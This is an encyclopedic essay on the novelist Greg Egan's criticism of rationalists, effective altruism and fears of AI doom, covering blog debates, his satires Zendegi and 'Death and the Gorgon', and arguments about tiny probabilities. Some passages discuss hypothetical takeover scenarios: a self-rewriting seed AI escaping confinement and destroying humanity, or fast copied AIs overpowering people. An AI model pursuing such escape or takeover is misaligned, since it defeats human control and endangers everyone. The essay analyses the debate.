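# Greg Egan's social media criticism of rationalists, effective altruism and AI doom

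## Egan's view of machine minds and his first dispute with transhumanists, 2008–2009

Greg Egan (born 1961) is an Australian science fiction writer. His novels about minds that run as software have many admirers among people who fear that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Since at least 2008 he has criticised and mocked those people, first in blog comments, later on Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky, and also in two works of fiction. His social media posts are short and many are jokes, so his reasoning is easier to find in his longer statements. The earliest of these are a blog debate from April 2008 and an interview published the following year.

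Egan told Russell B. Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997) that he had a degree in mathematics, had worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, and had written full-time since 1992. The most relevant of his early novels here are *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997). In *Permutation City*, people are just learning to copy their minds into computers, and the experience horrifies many of the copies. *Diaspora* starts about a thousand years from now, when most of civilisation is conscious software and considers this normal. Egan still publishes, and his home page lists a story in the May/June 2026 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*.

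The best known of the people Egan criticises is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its purpose was to work on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI designed to be safe and good for humans. He worries that an AI able to improve its own design may soon become far more capable than all of humanity, and that people will not survive it unless its makers have got its goals right. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and Yudkowsky later started LessWrong, a site about reasoning better, with a strong interest in AI. The community around the two sites calls itself rationalist. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, raised similar worries in academic work. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to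 try to work out how to do the most good, grew up alongside the rationalists, and many of its members came to rank AI risk among the most important causes.

Some of these people learned to think about software minds from Egan. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a LessWrong post about Egan's 2010 satire *Zendegi*, quotes Yudkowsky calling *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written". It also quotes him crediting *Diaspora* with changing how he thought about the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines smarter than people take over technical progress. Egan agrees with his targets that a mind is a natural process, that a computer could have one, and that our descendants may well live as software, but he rejects the fear of superintelligence that they draw from much the same picture.

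### Conscious software in the interviews

Egan takes the prospect of machine minds seriously outside his fiction too. In 1998 he told Marisa O'Keeffe of the online magazine *noise!* that he was fairly sure there would be conscious software in his lifetime. His modest example was a complete simulation of a lizard in a virtual environment. He said programmers might create such a mind before they realized it, and make it suffer. He thought it would be a horrible irony if simulations replaced laboratory rats but felt just as much pain.

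The same year, he told Carlos Pavón that he rejected the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that computers could never be conscious. He said that a computer given the built-in tools, flexibility and education of a human being would be as conscious as one, though getting there "might take a century or more". He had apparently not changed his mind about the timing a decade later. io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interview in which he argued that AI might be further away than people think, and that the delay might be a good thing.

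Egan is bolder about the long term. He told David Conyers in 2009 that it might be absurd to expect people to travel between the stars as data within a hundred years, but that it was equally absurd to imagine humanity flourishing for ten thousand years without achieving anything as robust as uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. In the same interview he said he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become alien and incomprehensible to us, an objection that rests on a theory of intelligence.

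### The debate under Blackford's post

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits. Its main organisation in 2008 was the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded ten years earlier, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Humanity 2.0*. In April 2008 Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher who sympathised with the movement but doubted some of its wilder proposals, published a blog post, "Transhumanism still at the crossroads". It received about 185 comments, several from Egan.

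He opened with an insult. As Blackford (2009), in *On the baggage of transhumanism*, quotes him, Egan considered the label "Transhumanist" to be "a useful filter to identify crackpots", and he advised anyone who did not want to sink with "the whole drooling sub-Nietzschean mob" to find another name, or do without one. Dale Carrico (2008), in *Greg Egan on the Transhumanists*, preserved longer extracts. A few transhumanists were thinking rationally about real prospects, Egan wrote there, but most might as well belong to a cargo cult founded on the idea that self-modifying AI "will have magical powers". (Cargo cults were Pacific island movements whose members performed rituals in the hope of bringing ships and planes full of goods.)

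Egan objected partly to the names "transhumanism" and "posthumanism", which sounded to him like "a suicide note for the species" because they suggested discarding everything about present human beings, which most people don't want. He also shared Blackford's concern that many prominent transhumanists were anti-egalitarian. He criticized people who believe it is their destiny to turn Jupiter into computronium (a hypothetical material with as much computing power as physics allows) so they can play 10<sup>20</sup> characters at once in a role-playing game. He thought them far more odious and dangerous than the ordinary person who finds the whole subject gibberish and would like a couple of children without cystic fibrosis.

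Egan's complaint most relevant to AI was that rank-and-file transhumanists could not distinguish between what is imminent, plausible in the medium term, possible eventually, and merely wished for.

Egan acknowledged that he had read few academic papers or manifestos on the subject and had formed his impression from the popular media and blogs he came across, so he declined to name any offenders. He also conceded that anyone who judged quantum mechanics this way would conclude that crackpots ran it. But he argued that quantum mechanics has a solid scientific core to withstand the noise, whereas transhumanism owes as much to science fiction fandom as to philosophy. Carrico, a harsher critic of the movement who agreed with most of the comments, still observed that Egan had reported impressions rather than offered a substantial critique. That seems right, because a filter for deciding whose blog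 to read can work well without showing whether a particular argument for AI risk is sound.

Transhumanists answered at length, including James Hughes, who then ran the World Transhumanist Association, and the writer PJ Manney. The argument spread to the Extropians mailing list, one of the movement's oldest forums. Some others shared Egan's doubts about the word "transhumanist". The association soon began operating as "Humanity+", partly because of concern about how the public understood the old name, and Blackford supported the change.

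### Hand-waving and the seed AI

Blackford also interviewed Egan in 2008 for the Australian magazine *Aurealis*, which published the interview in August 2009. Egan put the disagreement more carefully there. He told Blackford that every science fiction writer glosses over details to make invented technology work. He said too many transhumanists had forgotten this and assumed that any attractive idea was practical, and perhaps coming soon, if it did not break the laws of physics or logic.

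One of his examples was an email from a transhumanist who thought it criminal that not every intelligent person was working on uploading, since people who became immortal software would have no serious problems left. Egan was in favour of immortality, but he replied that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park". Though a critic of AI doom, he readily accepted that a technology of mind could cause a political catastrophe if it came too fast.

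The other example was close to Yudkowsky's programme, though Egan did not name him. Egan was amazed that people wanted to hand the planet to a benign superintelligence as quickly as possible, and that their main argument was the need to avoid enslavement by a malign one. Both kinds would begin as a "seed AI", a program clever enough to rewrite itself. Each new version would be cleverer, and so better at rewriting itself, until one was nearly omnipotent. Egan granted that this broke no law of physics or logic, but he said that those who thought it "overwhelmingly likely" were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

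That objection is fair against anyone who was certain, but weaker against someone who puts the chance at one in ten and thinks that is high enough to worry about. Egan did not address that position until a later exchange on the mathematician John Baez's blog. In the interview, however, he explains why he thinks the upper limit of intelligence is lower than people suppose.

### "A very large notebook"

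Blackford asked Egan about the successive blows that science has dealt to human pride since Copernicus, and Egan answered that the process has a limit. Blackford (2009) posted this answer on his blog, in *Interview with Greg Egan*, for readers to discuss. It is Egan's fullest statement, in his own name, that all general intelligences can understand the same things in principle and differ only in speed and memory. We can call this the universality claim.

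Egan began with Turing completeness. A computer is Turing complete if it can be programmed to carry out any calculation that any computer can perform, giving the same output for every input. This requires only a small set of basic operations. The definition assumes unlimited storage and sets no time limit, so one computer may take a billion times as long as another to do the same calculation. Egan's example was his 1988 Amiga 500, which could do anything his 2008 iMac could do if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He allowed one exception, "responding to external events in real time".

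He then says "I suspect that something broadly similar applies" to what minds can understand. In his view, other beings may think faster or have more facts to hand, but anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning works with the same general-purpose tools, and humans mastered it long ago. Aliens with a billion-year-old culture would have plenty to teach us, but we could follow all of it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

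In *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a novel set about twenty thousand years in the future, the characters regard it as established that once a mind has general intelligence, it can gain only more speed and more memory. The novel shows that Egan had been thinking along these lines for years before he offered the idea as his own suspicion, though it is not evidence that the idea is true.

Readers of Blackford's post attacked the step from computers to minds. One of them, wsinda, pointed out that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same argument a worm should be able to understand us. Egan's wording covers this case, since he claims equality only for beings capable of abstract reasoning. But he gives no argument that abstract reasoning is the last threshold, and humans might be unaware of a higher one, just as worms are presumably unaware of abstract reasoning.

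Another reader, D, compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same hardware, Rybka played about 400 Elo points better, which under the standard rating formula means an expected score of about ten points from every eleven games between them. The program a mind actually runs may therefore matter more than the programs it could run in principle.

Harald Striepe raised the problem of working memory. To grasp a complicated relationship, you have to hold many of its parts in your head at once, and a notebook does not obviously help with that. A sharper version of this worry is that a person could spend a million years working through an alien's thoughts on paper, one elementary step at a time, and reach the right answer, but might understand no more than the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who produces sensible Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Turing completeness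 guarantees that we could copy out the alien's conclusions, but Egan's claim depends on our being able to understand them.

The best support for Egan's view comes from how people learn hard subjects. Elsewhere in the *Aurealis* interview, he remarks that many card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus. Seemingly higher-order thought is often simple manipulation of unfamiliar objects, which become easy to hold in mind once a student knows them well. If this process has no limit, Egan is right. Nobody has shown that it has no limit, though the history of mathematics offers some encouragement.

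If Egan is right, the popular idea that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants is wrong, because we could ask it for an explanation, which an ant cannot do. No region of science would be permanently closed to humans, and an AI that rewrote itself would never arrive at a kind of thinking that we lacked. A recent philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also undermines the ant comparison by rejecting the assumption that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. On that view, a system can be outstanding at some tasks and fail at others that seem obvious.

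### Speed, copying and conquest

A fast mind could still be dangerous to compete with. If an AI ran a million times faster than a brain, it would get through a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Its owners, or the AI itself, could train it once and copy it as often as the hardware allowed. The copies could all have the skill of the best human in each field, and they might coordinate far better than people do. Rationalist readers made these points against Egan, and the universality claim doesn't answer them, because it concerns what a mind can understand eventually. The exception he made for the Amiga, which concerned external events in real time, covers most of what people fear, including wars, markets and races to build a weapon.

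Egan seems to have given part of an answer in the last comments of the 2008 thread. According to a critic who read that far, he expected people to keep pace with any AI of the day by using software tools that were not themselves conscious. This is partly right, since a person with a calculator doesn't need a fast mind to do arithmetic quickly. The critic objected that Egan was assuming people would always have the right tools at the right moment and would use them well. That assumption is weak, because if a tool can plan and act as quickly as the AI, its owner has to trust it with decisions there is no time to check. The owner then depends on the same kind of system that the tool was supposed to guard against.

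*Greg Egan and the SIAI?*, a LessWrong post, cites the Aztecs and the people of Hispaniola, the Caribbean island that Columbus reached in 1492, against Egan's argument. Ten thousand years of separate development had been enough to destroy them. The Taíno of Hispaniola had minds just as general as the Spaniards' and could have learned anything the Spaniards knew, but within about two generations hardly any of them remained.

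The example is an imperfect model of AI, because disease did much of the killing and Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of many thousands of local allies. It also doesn't refute the universality claim, since everyone involved was human. But it shows that having equal minds does little to protect the side with worse weapons, no immunity and no time to catch up.

Egan's own novel *Diaspora* points the same way. Its software citizens normally live hundreds of times faster than the "fleshers", the people who have kept biological bodies, and could surely have taken the Earth from them at any point in the nine centuries before the story opens. Instead they leave the fleshers alone, and when a burst of radiation from space threatens all biological life, two citizens go to warn them and offer them a way to upload. The fleshers are safe from the citizens because the citizens have no wish to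 harm them. Yudkowsky's institute was trying to find out how to build an AI that would also have no wish to harm people.

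## Mocking Friendly AI in a novel and in blog comments, 2010–2011

Egan made fun of that institute in *Zendegi*, a novel set in near-future Iran and published in Britain in June 2010. Most of the book concerns brain mapping, virtual reality and Iranian politics, and the satire takes up only a few scenes. In one, a stranger named Nate Caplan visits Nasim, a brain-mapping scientist. He tells her that he has an IQ of 160, is in perfect health, and can pay her half a million dollars on the spot if she will upload him first. As she pushes the door shut, he pants that she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

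The blog is obviously modeled on Overcoming Bias. One LessWrong reader thought the surname was a reference to Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Robin Hanson at George Mason University.

The Singularity Institute appears in the novel as the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. Its members plan to build a seed AI of the kind Egan had discussed with Blackford, and they expect a being with godlike powers to emerge from it within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire named Churchland gives the project his fortune in the hope of immortality. He also worries that al-Qaeda might otherwise build a despotic superintelligence first, the argument that had amazed Egan. Churchland dies disappointed, after the project has spent his five billion dollars on "padded salaries and empty verbiage". Fifteen years after he first announces his interest, it still promises a machine god within five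 years.

Nasim thinks "tenth-rate science fiction" has shaped Caplan's whole view of the world. This is a character's opinion, but it is close to what Egan had written about transhumanists in 2008.

The targets took the satire calmly. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes a review that called it "a bit feeble", because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock. A LessWrong reader who had finished the novel thought the portrait was rather flattering. Another did not recognise the community in Caplan, a ruthless millionaire who never procrastinates, saying that its real members struggled to write a few good pages a day. The same reader was puzzled that Egan would warn about the moral dangers of humanlike software while mocking people who were already worried about them. Hanson discussed the novel on Overcoming Bias, where some commenters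 were more irritated. One complained that stories about becoming more than human nearly always end with the message that readers were right to stay as they are.

### Egan's comments on John Baez's blog

Egan was blunter when he wrote in his own name. In the summer of 2010 the mathematical physicist John Baez decided to leave quantum gravity and similar subjects and do something to help the planet. He interviewed Yudkowsky that autumn while working out what to do. Yudkowsky argued that millions of bright people already worked on the environment, so one more would make little difference, and he hoped Baez would turn to AI. Baez answered on his blog on 24 April 2011, in a post that the LessWrong thread *What To Do* quotes at some length. He preferred his own Azimuth Project, which was developing the mathematics of networks to understand complex systems. But the interview had helped persuade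 him to avoid the usual kind of environmentalism and try something new.

Egan commented twice under the post. In the first comment, he wrote that "the Yudkowsky/Bostrom strategy" was to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjust the figures until working on or donating to their pet projects came out ahead of everything else. He said they combined this with an appeal to the vanity of "saving the universe", and he called their advice to rational altruists "just laughable".

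In the second comment, Egan said that Yudkowsky was welcome to live by his own hunches, but that nobody else had to take seriously his "land-grabs on terms like 'rationality' and 'altruism'" just because they could not prove his probabilities wrong. He said the world has an almost limitless supply of people who think their ideas are of earth-shattering importance and expect everyone else to follow them or spend a lifetime refuting them. He was relieved that Baez showed no sign of selling a kidney to fund Friendly AI. Egan planned to return to his day job until he had time for the Azimuth Project, refugee support, or other good work that made no claim to decide "the fate of all sentient life".

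Another LessWrong thread, *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3*, contains Egan's answer to a member who asked what he would do with $100,000 that he had to give to charity. He said he would spend a week or two looking for a tropical medicine research programme where that much money could make a significant difference. If he found none, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières, which he already supported. He did not believe in an "existential threat" from AI, and he expected $100,000 to have a negligible effect on whatever benefits AI research might bring.

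This is nearly what an effective altruist would do, although Egan later satirised that movement in a story. He did not object to comparing charities by how much good the money would do, unless somebody had made up the decisive number.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

A made-up probability can determine the result of an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose, for example, that humanity has 10<sup>16</sup> lives ahead of it (a billion people alive at any time for a billion years, each living to a hundred). A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving that future saves ten million lives in expectation. If the chance is one in 10<sup>15</sup>, it saves ten.

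A health charity that is certain to save a thousand lives looks far worse than the project under the first estimate and far better under the second. The two are equal at a probability of one in 10<sup>13</sup>. Nobody has past cases or other evidence to show whether the project's probability is higher or lower than that, so the result of the comparison depends on which probability someone picks.

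The stakes are just as easy to change. Someone whose argument fails at a probability of one in 10<sup>15</sup> can add the people who might one day live around other stars, and multiply the total by a trillion. One commenter in the interview thread openly reasoned this way, writing that after a good Singularity there would be so much more of whatever you care about that "it does always outweigh the tiny probability of it happening".

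Baez agreed with Egan about this. He called multiplying a very large benefit by a very small probability "a highly unstable way to make decisions". He also thought averages were a good guide for someone making the same small bet repeatedly, but a poor one for choosing a career, which most people do once or twice and without being able to list all the options. A LessWrong member objected that, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the average of *something*, so Baez's caution ought to show up in how he values the outcomes. The objection holds for someone who can rank all the options, which Baez said he could not do, and it doesn't supply the missing probability.

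Yudkowsky had described the problem himself in 2007. In *Pascal's Mugging* he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. An AI that weighed every outcome by its probability, however small, might hand over the money, because a few extra symbols make the number of victims enormously larger but the threat only a little less plausible. Yudkowsky did not think the AI should pay, but he had no satisfactory rule that would stop it.

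Philosophers have since found that any such rule leads to problems. Suppose someone offers you a series of trades, each of which reduces your current chance of success by one percent but makes the good you would do a thousand times greater. Every trade looks attractive, but after 2,500 of them your chance is about one in 80 billion. To avoid this, you must refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to justify refusing that one in particular. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who reject tiny chances of vast value face this difficulty and some stranger ones, such as having their ranking of options depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He concludes that accepting the gambles is more plausible. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that similar problems arise even for people who reject expected utility theory. They also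 point out that anyone who accepts every such gamble will prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good that is certain.

So Egan could not simply have said that tiny probabilities never count. He didn't need to, because the philosophers' puzzles state the odds, and his complaint was about odds that nobody knows.

### Who thought the probability was tiny?

Replying under Baez's post, Yudkowsky disagreed that the odds of badly made AI wiping us out were small, and put them at "easily larger than 10%". He said that if someone could show by a qualitative argument that they were under 1%, his side would drop AI until it had dealt with everything more realistic, because other neglected dangers such as nanotechnology would then matter more. That offer suggests he was not adjusting the figures to suit his project. He was also reluctant to give exact probabilities on such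 topics, and regarded false precision as a sin.

In another LessWrong thread, *People neglect small probability events*, Yudkowsky said he kept telling the institute's people never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing", because it sounded like an attempt to shut down debate and like the defence of a weak argument. His need to repeat this suggests that some of them were saying it. The thread also quotes the charity evaluator GiveWell, which told the institute that some people had urged GiveWell to support the work even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. GiveWell called this a Pascal's Mugging and refused. Egan was therefore attacking an argument that people did use, though Yudkowsky was the wrong person to attribute it to.

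The same dispute resurfaced in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that nobody understood AI risk well enough to tell one absurdly small probability from another. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews was right that the philosophy was shaky, but that the AI risk movement mostly agreed with him and did not depend on the argument.

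One LessWrong member was pleased to see a number at last, and asked for the calculation behind the 10% and for a date. Another tried to calculate a probability by breaking the disaster into steps: people eventually write a program with human-level intelligence that can modify itself; it improves until nobody can predict it; it escapes any confinement; it is then able to destroy humanity; and a computer with a lethal goal will pursue that goal. He could not see how anyone rational would get a total below 12%, provided civilisation lasted long enough.

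But the total is very sensitive to the guesses. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and five at 30% each give about a quarter of one percent, which is low enough for Yudkowsky to give up on AI. Egan's point about intuition applies here too, although people can argue and look for evidence about whether a step's probability is 90% or 30%, which they can't do when choosing between one in 10<sup>9</sup> and one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

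Another reader asked whether Egan understood how a small yearly chance can build into near certainty. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance of disaster within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. This assumes that the years are independent, and they may not be. If self-improving AI of the feared kind is impossible, it is impossible every year, so someone who is 90% sure of that should never put the total risk above 10%. The reader's point also matters little if the yearly risk is tiny, since one in a billion a year is only about one in ten million over a century.

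Even if the danger is large, a single donor's effect on it may be tiny, which gives Egan's remark about the $100,000 some force. Suppose the risk is 10% and ten billion dollars of research would halve it. On average, $100,000 would then lower the risk by one in two million. With seven billion people alive in 2011, that would save 3,500 lives, without counting future generations, and no tropical medicine programme could easily match it with the same money. If the same research would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the donation would save seven. The answer still depends on a guess about how well the research would work, but no longer on trillions of unborn people.

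Egan never explained under Baez's post why he thought the scenarios "immensely unlikely". His known reason is the universality claim, which does not rule out an AI that is merely very fast and easy to copy. He also conceded in the second comment that the arguments against Yudkowsky were appeals to intuition, like Yudkowsky's own. If so, he was entitled to spend his time on something else, but he could not support calling the scenarios "immensely unlikely".

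A member of LessWrong made a better case against a sudden explosion of intelligence. Most computer scientists believe that for many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, no program can find the best answer quickly in every case. The member argued that an AI rewriting its own software would run into such limits and would then need better hardware, which requires factories and cooperative humans. Others replied that a good answer is usually enough, and that software still had plenty of room to improve, since people in 2011 could do many things no program could. The member thought the limits made an explosion much less likely, though not impossible.

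### Vanity and the word "rationality"

The charge of vanity is hard to assess, and it matters less because people's motives for working on Friendly AI have no bearing on the odds. Some LessWrong members talked like people with a mission. One had given up video games and cut down on parties to work harder towards utopia. But the member who started the thread about Baez's post was afraid that accepting the case for Friendly AI would make him lose the things he valued, and another thought wearing a tinfoil hat would be only slightly less embarrassing than working on it.

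Egan's criticism of the language was better justified. The member who started the thread wrote that Baez, and others who understood the arguments for Friendly AI but still chose something else, seemed to be "rationalizing" (making excuses). He had doubts himself, and later said he partly agreed with Egan. Another member cautioned him against assuming this so quickly, since people may honestly estimate the probabilities differently. That was right, and it's a pity that it had to be said on a site about reasoning well. If choosing Friendly AI is the test of rationality, Baez had failed before anyone compared his estimates with Yudkowsky's.

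## The cult charge in Egan's posts and in "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan later went further than his remark about "land-grabs" on the word "rationality" and called the people responsible "the cult". Someone on Twitter found it funny that the LessWrong crowd liked his books. Egan replied that he thought they had noticed his opinion of them, but that some "still like the, err, 'early, funny ones'", which predate "the cult" and so don't mock it. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a long LessWrong review of a novella Egan published in 2024, quotes the exchange without a date.

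The joke comes from Woody Allen's film *Stardust Memories* (1980), in which a comic director turns to serious work but keeps meeting people, including visiting aliens, who prefer his early, funny films. Egan's career went the other way, from the fairly solemn *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* to jokes about rationalists, which began with *Zendegi*.

He was half right about his readers. Both of the novels that Yudkowsky praised date from the 1990s, and the LessWrong reviewer also prefers Egan's early books. But the reviewer's explanation is that the invented physics in the later books is hard to follow. The change in subject matter is probably another reason. As far as one LessWrong commenter could tell, Egan's recent novels have no uploads, immortality or artificial minds. *Dichronauts* (2017), set in a universe with two dimensions of time, has much less that an admirer of *Permutation City*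 would recognise, and it has no rationalist characters whose portrayal could offend readers.

Hardly any other posts of this kind can still be found. None has turned up about the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Nor has any turned up about the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Californian rationalists and that police have linked to several killings, or about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the weeks after FTX fell, Egan (2022) tweeted about a wormhole experiment and which Don DeLillo novel to try next. In the Mastodon posts that one mirror site preserves from October 2025 to March 2026, Egan (2026) wrote about photon rockets, films, Sydney's heat and the failings of chatbots,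 but not about rationalists.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist well known among rationalists, wrote in the comments under the review that Egan had blocked him on Twitter years earlier, though he could not recall ever emailing Egan, replying to him or tweeting at him. Branwen is the only source for this, and he was arguing at the time that Egan was rigid and fanatical. Even if his account is accurate, we can learn little from it, since people can block a stranger just because they dislike his public posts.

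### Optimized Giving

The novella explains better than the tweet what Egan might mean by a cult. In *Death and the Gorgon* (Egan, 2024), Beth, the sheriff of a small Colorado town, goes to an abandoned coal mine where a vault has caved in. The vault held the frozen heads of about a hundred people who had hoped that future medicine would revive them. Many had won their places in a lottery for the terminally ill that belongs to a charity called Optimized Giving (OG). Beth and a colleague at the FBI come to suspect that the winners earned the prize by committing murders for organised crime.

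"Death and the Gorgon" appeared in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, whose readers voted it the best novella of the year, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Asimov's Reader Poll 2025* (2025). Readers outside LessWrong could also see that the story had real targets. Takács (2024), in *AI tomorrow, or today?*, recommended it for its "strange yet eerily familiar tech cults".

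OG is a caricature of the longtermist wing of effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a major consideration, or the main one, in deciding what to do now. A professor who studies people who have left OG tells Beth that they are angry about "the hubris, the deception, and the waste of money". The professor explains that OG spends nothing on climate change because it does not regard it as an existential threat. OG also equates any delay in spreading humanity through space at close to the speed of light with murdering everyone who would otherwise have lived.

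The LessWrong reviewer recognises the last point as a "somewhat uncharitably phrased summary" of Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste*. The professor also leaves out Bostrom's conclusion that utilitarians who count a happy life that never begins as a loss should care much more about whether humanity survives to settle space than about how soon it does so. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a delay of ten million years loses one percent of the total, which is no worse than adding one percentage point to the risk of losing everything. Someone who accepted this reasoning would happily wait a very long time for a safer AI, whereas OG, as the professor describes it, would be in a hurry.

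Egan's criticism of invented numbers is stronger. His narrator describes web forums that mix real debunking of fallacies with far more dubious claims. Their members pretend to quantify the likelihood and harm of implausible scenarios, then act on the answers as if they were beyond question, even though they rest on numbers "plucked out of the air". Egan had said much the same about Yudkowsky and Bostrom in his own name on Baez's blog, so readers can safely take the narrator's opinion as his own.

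The novella also describes how someone comes to believe such things. Anna, a bright teenager, arrives at the forums healthily sceptical and could have had fun picking the arguments apart, but she is worn down by peer pressure, "the phony gravitas of trillions of future deaths averted" and endless slogans of the form "X is the mind-killer", where X is anything that might challenge the group's delusions. The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which characters recite that fear is the mind-killer. Yudkowsky borrowed it for an essay called *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, in which he advised people to keep party politics out of their examples because it makes them defend their own side instead of thinking.

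Egan's description of Anna is plausible. When trillions of lives are supposed to be at stake, saying "I doubt it" can feel like a moral failing. Some doubters go quiet and others leave. Newcomers then find a crowd of clever people who nearly all agree, and reasonably take that agreement as evidence, although the crowd agrees partly because doubters have left.

### Twirling a rope

Elsewhere in the story, Beth compares OG's believers, who imagine they control how much happiness there will be in the next trillion years, to a child who hopes to break the laws of relativity by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The reviewer finds much of the satire thin but calls this comparison substantive.

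The child reasons that the longer a twirling rope is, the faster its far end moves. At one turn a second, the end of a 30,000-mile rope should move slightly faster than light. The formula is right, but the child has assumed that the whole rope turns together, when a real rope passes a pull along from each piece to the next. Even in a steel cable, a tug travels at only about three miles a second, so the far end of a million-mile cable would not move for nearly four days. The cable would snap long before its end reached any great speed.

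Much of what people do to influence the future probably fades in the same way. A charity that tries to improve the values people hold in the year 3000 has to work through a thousand years of other people's decisions.

Extinction is the longtermists' best answer to this, because its effects do not fade. If everybody dies this century, there will be no people in the next trillion years. But even here Beth has a point about the trillion years. If humanity survives this century and then faces a 1% risk of extinction in every later one, it will last on average about another hundred centuries, or ten thousand years. To expect a trillion years, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in ten billion per century and keep it there. Anyone who claims credit for the whole trillion is assuming that our descendants will become almost perfectly safe from extinction.

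Ten thousand years of human life is still an enormous amount to save, and people alive now have their own reasons for not wanting to be killed. The rope comparison therefore works well against the grandest calculations, but less well against the fear that AI will kill us within a few decades. It also doesn't settle whether OG, or anyone else, can do anything about that.

One LessWrong commenter who had finished the novella suggested, generously, that Beth might accept that AI could be dangerous one day but think the danger is too distant for anything we do now to affect the outcome. That would be a respectable position, but it is hard to reconcile with her last line, which mocks "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent" ("they" being computers).

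### The reply from LessWrong

The reviewer admits to belonging to the subculture Egan mocks and concedes a good deal to him. The professor's line about hubris and deception "resonated", and the reviewer thinks money helped to corrupt effective altruism. The reviewer reads the murders as exaggerating a real willingness in the movement to let the ends justify the means. Effective altruist organisations took money from Bankman-Fried, though not from the mob for arranging killings. He went into business to make money for the cause, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The charities he funded didn't know that FTX was dishonest, and presumably most of OG's believers don't know about the murders either.

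That comparison is a little generous to Egan, because in his story the charity's own insiders arrange the crimes, whereas the FTX fraud happened inside a donor's company. But the donor and some of his closest colleagues were committed effective altruists, so the movement could not treat him as just a donor.

The reviewer's main objection is that Egan dismisses ideas without refuting them. The narrator dismisses several ideas as clichés from old science fiction: that superintelligent AIs will conquer the world, that the universe will turn out to be a simulation, and that aliens will annihilate us because we were too slow to colonise the galaxy. The reviewer points out that an idea does not become false because a science fiction writer has used it. Egan's own *Permutation City* explored simulated worlds years before Bostrom published on the subject.

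Bostrom's simulation argument compares the number of simulated histories with the number of real ones. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred learns to simulate its ancestors and runs a thousand simulated histories. There are then a thousand simulated histories for every hundred real ones, so people who cannot tell which kind they are living in should put the chance that theirs is simulated at about ten in eleven. A critic can avoid this conclusion by arguing that hardly any civilisations gain this ability, that hardly any would choose to use it, or that simulated people would not be conscious. Egan has held for decades that software can be conscious, so he has fewer objections available than most critics.

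The aliens probably come from Robin Hanson's work on why the sky looks empty. If some civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, light from their works reaches us only shortly before they do, so most observers would see an empty sky until quite late. The reviewer finds both arguments reasonable and would be glad to hear what is wrong with them, but adds that nobody in the community seems worried about alien competition, because they all expect trouble from AI first.

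On AI, the reviewer asks why Egan treats the belief that computers might become extremely powerful as the mark of a contemptible group. Egan's own fiction contains artificial minds at odds with their makers. In "Steve Fever" (2007), tiny machines take over people's bodies in a hopeless attempt to bring back the dead man who built them. The reviewer also points to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. The reviewer thinks it would be hard to call them all liars or dupes.

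The statement had some ties to the subculture. The Center for AI Safety drafted and circulated it, and the reviewer jokes that this was "arguably cult activity", since the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, credits an effective altruist careers organisation with influencing his choice of work. The signatures don't prove that the danger is real, and the statement gives no probability. But Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers building neural networks, and came to fear the technology without spending their teens on the forums as Anna did. If people like them can hold the belief, holding it is poor evidence that someone has joined a cult.

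A group can also be right and still behave like a cult, a point that helps Egan's critics less. The Pythagoreans had initiations and, by tradition, a taboo on beans, but their theorem is true. The reviewer thinks there are "a lot" of grandiose and cultish elements in longtermist effective altruism, and points out that a group can warn its members about peer pressure and still suffer from it. Yudkowsky wrote an essay called *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*.

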